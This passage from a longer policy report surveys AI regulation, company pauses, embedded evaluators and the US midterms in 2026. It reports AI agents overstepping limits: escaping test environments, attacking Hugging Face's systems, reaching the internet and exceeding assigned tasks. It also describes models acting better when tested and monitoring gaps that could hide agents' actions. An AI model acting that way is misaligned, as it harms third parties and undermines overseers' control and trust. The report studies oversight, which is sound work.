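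The Act is weakest on accidents inside a company. It applies to models on the European market and exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless expects developers of models with systemic risk to manage dangers from the start of training. If a developer challenged a penalty for an accident during testing, a court would have to decide how binding that expectation is.

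### Three American states

In September 2025, California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law specifically on catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it later amended to resemble California's law.

| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above similar thresholds |
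| What they must disclose | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the Commission | Safety framework and a report on each new model, to the public; serious incidents, to the state within 15 days | Safety framework, to the public; serious incidents, to the state within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Expected in most cases under the code of practice | Not required, but developers must describe any use of outside evaluators | Not required |
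| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, but other governments are more likely to watch California's because it has been in force the longest. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

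Safety frameworks were voluntary promises until SB 53 required large developers to follow the ones they publish. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating this requirement by not publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But the law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain, and a developer can weaken its own framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives its reasons.

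The law's definitions turned out to be a bigger problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The likely reason is that the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can meet neither condition.

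An earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, might have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against severe harm, hire independent auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Wiener told Pho that it was a mistake not to cover such incidents.

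OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Supporting a stricter law commits a company to little before it passes, and a company can influence the amendments it helps to write. Even so, OpenAI changed its position after a single incident, which Wiener's two years of argument had not persuaded it to do. Newsom later signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

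### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. In mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance of passing an AI law before the November elections. On 29 September, Trump and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and said they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

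The accord includes Meta, which rejected the European code, but signatories face no penalty for doing nothing. It also left open who will pay the evaluators, how much they may see and to whom they will report, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

A voluntary promise can still create legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum delete its models because the company had misled its users, and a developer that announces audits and then obstructs them might face a similar deception charge. However, a regulator would have to be willing to bring the case. The FTC has opened an investigation into the leading AI developers, but its leadership answers to the president who negotiated the accord.

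### Five decisions to stop or hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work or withheld a model at least five times in 2026. In each case the company decided to do so without an order from a court or regulator.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Tests in which Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws | General release of the model | No date set | Access for selected organisations, to repair their software |
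| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned training run waited until 28 August | Work that met stricter controls |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Cybersecurity tests with outside partners, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Other training |
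| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests in which agents tried to escape |
| OpenAI, late September | Tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its assigned tasks | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | Sale of the previous version, GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic's own tests best explain its April decision to restrict the model's release. The decision came three months before the Hugging Face attack, and no American law prevented a full release. Commercial motives may also have contributed, because a restricted release brought Anthropic closer to large customers and reinforced its reputation for caution.

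OpenAI's August pause had a different origin. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Because Hugging Face already knew, OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet, and breaking into another company's computers could lead to lawsuits. But even a developer unconcerned about publicity or lawsuits would have had a reason to stop, since agents that can break out may also damage its own systems. The published record does not show how much each of these motives mattered.

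Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that OpenAI's trouble led Anthropic to examine its own tests more closely or to report what it found sooner. The resulting pause was a response to a fault the company had discovered in how it ran those tests, and not only to public anger.

The September pause looks most like an engineering decision. OpenAI stopped training when a model exploited a configuration error, then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted about as long as the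 repairs. California had already announced an investigation, and the legal risk may have made the company quicker to stop.

OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, the public could not have known that the closely watched pause was over.

OpenAI's tests gave it a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but outside pressure may have affected how seriously it took the results. An agent that exceeds its instructions would be a risky product for any company, and a much riskier one for a company under investigation because its agents had done that. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released the same model with a warning. Nobody outside the company can check this, and probably few people inside it know for certain.

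Employees' influence is the hardest to trace, because they can object in private meetings. Staff of AI companies have also spoken publicly, as in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about how fast development should go. California's lawsuit quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a real risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Regulators take such warnings seriously because they come from people who have seen the systems and, in many cases, own shares in the company.

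### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after researchers had left his company and warned about existential risks. He called for slower development of advanced models and proposed three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress. Eventually, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

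Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Trump rejected a slowdown. None of the executives who supported the essay set a date for slowing down or a limit on what they would train, so they could agree with Amodei without changing their plans.

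Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a firmer commitment. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's capabilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but would not stop merely because its safeguards were inadequate.

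Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing the pledge. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Tests of dangerous capabilities had also been less clear-cut than it had hoped in 2023, so the company often couldn't be sure whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards would need help from governments, which had shown little interest. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

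The February change and the September essay are more consistent than they seem, because in both Anthropic maintained that slowing down works only if competitors slow down too. Critics can fairly reply that the 2023 pledge was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. This case does not settle whether a voluntary pause can survive competition, but Anthropic gave up its pledge before any outsider had tried to hold the company to it. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

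### California's case against OpenAI

The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. In the press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta argued that developers are responsible for cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. He sued the company on 16 November.

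The lawsuit makes two claims, neither of which relies on a new AI law. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The second claim is that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that harm a whole community, such as pollution.

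OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has investigated openly and that the state has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

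California is seeking small fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted the 80 cases as one violation each for the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately, but the other remedies matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. An order about how a developer may test its models would constrain the company's operations more than anything in SB 53.

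No court has ruled on the claims. The nuisance claim may be hard to win because judges have disagreed about how far to extend a doctrine that originally covered blocked roads and foul smells. To prove deception, the state must also connect particular promises to particular failures. Even so, the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which would help other regulators and anyone whose systems its agents entered. By late October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

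### Evaluators inside the companies

The most concrete result of the September promises is that outsiders now work inside both companies. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the attack arose much earlier in development. Such testing can also miss dangers that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

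Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, who have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

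METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does limited reviews and needs permission to publish them.

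Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. Accenture has an obvious reason to be lenient, because it sells Anthropic's products. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

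In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators, so employees who want to speak frankly to them have to rely mostly on the company's goodwill.

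On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describes the non-profit's six-week review of whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it was not allowed to examine.

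These terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the internal messages in which staff discuss problems. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Korbak called the original promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

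Observers disagree about why OpenAI set up the programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes it to political pressure, because the company linked it to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, and welcomes the programme but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Both views have some merit, since no law required the programme, but OpenAI had made two public promises in a month, its main rival had already acted, and a state was investigating it. The programme roughly met the vaguer of the two promises.

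Outsiders have already found problems that OpenAI had missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

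## Elections, lobbying and local votes on data centres

Outside evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic on terms the companies accepted. Congress could impose terms on every American developer, and most Americans say in polls that they want more regulation of AI. But Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the November 2026 elections.

### Why a majority can lose

Political scientists disagree about how closely American policy follows public opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to national policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and people around the 90th income percentile, and determined whether the main interest groups were, on balance, for or against it. They then checked whether the government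 made the change within four years. Middle-income support predicted the outcome on its own, but had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Both of these groups appeared to have substantial influence.

Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion lawmakers followed. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the original method would understate ordinary people's influence even if it were substantial.

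These objections weaken Gilens and Page's claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but not their finding that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43% of the time.

Part of the reason is that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, as Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A safety law might cost an AI developer tens of millions of dollars a year, so the company can justify hiring lobbyists to stop it. A voter would gain a slightly lower risk of disaster whether or not she wrote to her senator.

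Low salience makes this worse, because a senator who votes against AI safeguards loses only the supporters who care enough to change their vote.

American bills also face many veto points, stages at which a determined minority or a single official can stop them. A bill normally has to pass a committee and a full vote in each chamber, and then the president has to sign it. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes because opponents can otherwise refuse to end debate. If a bill had an independent 70% chance of passing each of these five stages, it would become law about one time in six.

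### How much AI mattered to voters

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of whether concern about AI affects votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 56% of voters in NBC News' exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their choice for Congress. In other polls that year, AI ranked well down the list of voters' priorities.

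| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country, one choice only | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, October | Whether each of 16 issues was very important to their vote | 44%, in 11th place |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |

In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 29% of likely voters named the cost of living as the biggest issue, while AI reached only 4% even counting second choices. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of voters called the economy very important, nearly twice the share who said the same of AI. AI was very important to 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republicans. Gallup found in late October that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were voters' top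 priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

These results are compatible, because a voter can name many major factors but only one biggest issue. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so it could count a voter who was angry about electricity bills but had no opinion about chatbots. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since Echelon's poll came before the attack on Hugging Face and most of the campaign, but the questions differ too much to show it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives the most sensible summary of the evidence, that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

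An issue of this kind can still decide a close race, but only if it changes how people vote or whether they vote. Someone who was going to vote Democratic anyway could truthfully tell NBC that AI was a major factor, so that answer doesn't show that AI had either effect.

### What the super PACs spent

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions more to an associated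 non-profit on condition that it spent none of the money on elections.

The contest differed somewhat from the one Olson's theory predicts, because one part of the AI industry was paying to elect people who would regulate it. Voters who wanted regulation therefore didn't have to fund the campaign for it themselves, but they also had little say in what regulation the campaign backed.

According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, or 85%. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, or 59%. A few races were still undecided at the time. Other counts of the money are much lower:

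| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | At least $117 million | Both networks, partly from Public First's own figures |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| Gage | $72.3 million | Federal records up to 6 November, including smaller groups that favour regulation |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, takes her figure from the Tech Influence Watch tracker. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts only independent expenditures, which are payments for advertising and similar work for or against a particular federal candidate. Gage's count therefore excludes spending on staff, general advertising about AI, and state races, including the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Republican candidate for governor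 of Florida. Late payments may also be missing, because the committees' final reports were not due until December. These differences probably explain most of the gap between the totals, though no source reconciles its figure with the others.

The win rates are weak evidence of either network's influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on candidates in safe seats, who would almost certainly have won without the money. Gage lists three competitive general-election races that it entered, and it lost all of them. Public First's results mostly followed party lines. The Democrats it backed generally won and the Republicans it backed generally lost, although both supported broadly the same cause.

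Two smaller groups that oppose the AI industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, also targeted candidates, all of whom lost. Most were Republicans in a very bad year for the party, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing. One of the exceptions was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. The swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not enough to show that AI was the cause.

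Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two big networks also largely avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. A voter could watch one of these advertisements without learning what policy its sponsor wanted. A win for a candidate they supported was therefore not evidence that voters agreed with the sponsor about AI.

Spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to buy goodwill with candidates who will win anyway. But the candidates Leading the Future backs have not been entirely reliable. Byron Donalds, who won in Florida, supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Goodwill is more likely to influence decisions that outsiders may never learn about, such as a committee member's decision not to schedule a hearing.

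### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In late 2025 he was one of many Democrats seeking an open congressional seat in Manhattan. If he lost, other legislators might be less willing to write similar laws. The plan copied the approach of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily to punish critics in 2024. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* says the two operations shared staff and reports a first payment of $118,350 against Bores.

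The attack helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores had been far from the front of the field and that becoming the industry's first enemy brought him useful attention. By the primary in June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

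Leading the Future could claim a victory because Bores lost. But his supporters had outspent it by nearly two to one, and Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not chosen an opponent of regulation over a supporter. Without the advertising, Bores might have won or might equally have remained an obscure candidate.

The network also lost funding after the race. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's involvement that he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, a change that voters had not brought about. Another major donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

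Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He suggests the PACs had realised how unpopular their industry was. They may also have judged that money has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. Leading the Future gave a similar reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

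### The Senate race in South Carolina

In the final weeks of the campaign, Leading the Future's network made an exception for Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham was at risk of losing. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the network put $4.8 million into the race. Federal records showed $3.2 million by 6 November, and NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million.

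Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote. Andrews will be the first Democrat in more than two decades to represent South Carolina in the Senate. Brad Carson, a leader of Public First, concluded that supporting data centres "can't help you".

Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support, after opponents had tied her to data centres, but the result doesn't show that data centres caused her defeat. Andrews also ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, and Republicans lost many seats that the AI industry had ignored. The network probably entered the race because Graham was already losing ground, in which case its spending reflected her weakness rather than causing it.

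### AI and the Democratic wave

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the scale of the Republican defeat to the rising cost of living and the war in Iran, and notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. These factors would have produced a good year for Democrats even if data centres had not been an issue.

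The best evidence for a separate AI effect comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for a Democratic House candidate and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats when the researchers compared people with the same party loyalty, ideology and background.

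That comparison rules out the most obvious explanation, that Democrats dislike data centres more, but others remain. A voter furious about her electricity bill might have blamed both the data centre and the president, and would have voted against his party anyway. Some voters may have picked a candidate first and adopted the candidate's views on data centres later. Because the survey questioned people only once, it cannot show which came first.

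CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans. The issue was not important enough to them to outweigh party loyalty, which limits how large the effect could have been.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his campaign and called Senator Jon Husted their "face". Brown beat Husted by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Data centres could have accounted for this five-point margin in a state that Trump had carried three times, but so could petrol prices. A better test would be whether Republicans lost more votes in places where a data centre was planned than in otherwise similar places where none was.

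On the available evidence, AI probably added to the Democrats' majority but did not create it. Even without proof, though, politicians who believe that ties to the AI industry lose votes will avoid them. Pew's polling gives some support to that belief. 61% of registered voters said they disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% said they liked them. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them.

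### Who may override state laws

Before the election, federal AI policy was mainly about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The AI industry wants a single national standard, and the Trump administration had tried to stop states from setting their own.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, objects that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. An order can direct federal lawyers and put conditions on some grants, but overriding a state law normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation based on one.

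In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement arguing, on different grounds, that a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's original AI Act wherever the two conflicted, even if Congress had never said so. EPIC answered that the FTC lacks this power as well. A policy statement sets out how an agency interprets the law, and a court can disagree.

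Neither measure had struck down a state law by the end of November 2026. But a state may back down before a judge rules, as Colorado did when it replaced its Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing. Small states have limited legal budgets, so the threat of being sued or losing a grant can achieve part of what a statute would.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent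 catastrophic risk. The power to suspend internal use would address the gap in California's law that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

In return, the original bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers to be open about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would be a minimum and would override only state laws that protect people less.

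Incident reporting deadlines illustrate the difference between full preemption and a federal floor. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Suppose the federal deadline were seven days. Under full preemption, it would apply everywhere, and New Yorkers would lose the faster reports. With a federal floor, New York's deadline would stand and only California's would change. A floor would be harder to apply if a state required reports within a day but covered fewer kinds of incident, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

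With a floor, the industry would lose much of what it hoped to get from the bill, because companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that these differences hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected instead to a clause in the proposed federal law that would block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

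Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by early December, and she may proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI systems to build more capable ones. Democrats can pass it in the House on their own, but they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

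The election made it much easier for supporters of regulation to pass a bill in the House, but Trump could still veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, an override would also need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Butler and Fiefia both doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

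Some AI-related bills can attract that many votes. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on building permits that would also have federal regulators protect households from the costs of supplying data centres with electricity. The vote was only procedural, but a similar margin on final passage would be enough to override a veto in the Senate. It probably helped that the bill deals with electricity bills and not with the safety of AI models.

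The power to block legislation can also protect regulation. A president who wants to abolish state AI laws needs a statute, and House Democrats can now block one. If Congress does nothing, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in force, and other states can add their own. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Deadlock in Washington is therefore worse for companies that want a single, light national standard than for people who want regulation, although states cannot easily deal with risks that cross their borders.

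The new majorities can also hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. But Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

Local ballot measures gave voters a more direct way to obstruct AI companies in November. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts 41 measures on data centres in ten states, about half of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects.

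Other trackers list between 44 and 47 measures, depending on what they include and when they stopped counting, but all show that the industry won almost none of them. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes in total, 77% of them in favour of restrictions.

The data centre measures were local and many were not bans, so headlines about states banning data centres were misleading. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote. Elsewhere, voters approved temporary halts, limits on energy use, or a requirement that residents approve each project. A measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can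 reverse it.

These towns were not typical of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so they appeared where opponents had already organised. But national polls also show opposition, with 76% in the NBC exit poll saying they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Data centres reverse the usual advantage of organised interests. The noise and building work affect people who live near one another and know which project to blame, while the benefits go to AI users worldwide. Residents therefore have a strong reason to attend a planning meeting. A local vote can also take effect without the consent of Congress or the president. Capital B cites an estimate, made by a group that opposes data centres, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1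 but still lost.

### What the opponents object to

Most objections to data centres would apply to any large industrial building. In the August survey reported by The Conversation, respondents explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, given by 28%, and one of them feared that a data centre would drain the region's water reserves. Another 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it.

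In Echelon's June poll, 62% of voters opposed a data centre for AI in their community, compared with 53% of the same voters for one that handled searches and video streaming. Most of the people who opposed the AI data centre would probably have opposed the other too. Most voters also believed that data centres strain the electricity grid (78%) and use too much local water (74%). After reading several arguments in favour of data centres, 58% still opposed one for AI.

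A company can meet many of these objections by paying for its own power lines, choosing a cooling system that uses less water, or building farther from houses. Trump had already asked technology companies to promise to cover their own electricity costs. Such concessions are a real success for a town, but the company can still train the same AI in the data centre.

### Less computing power, or later and elsewhere

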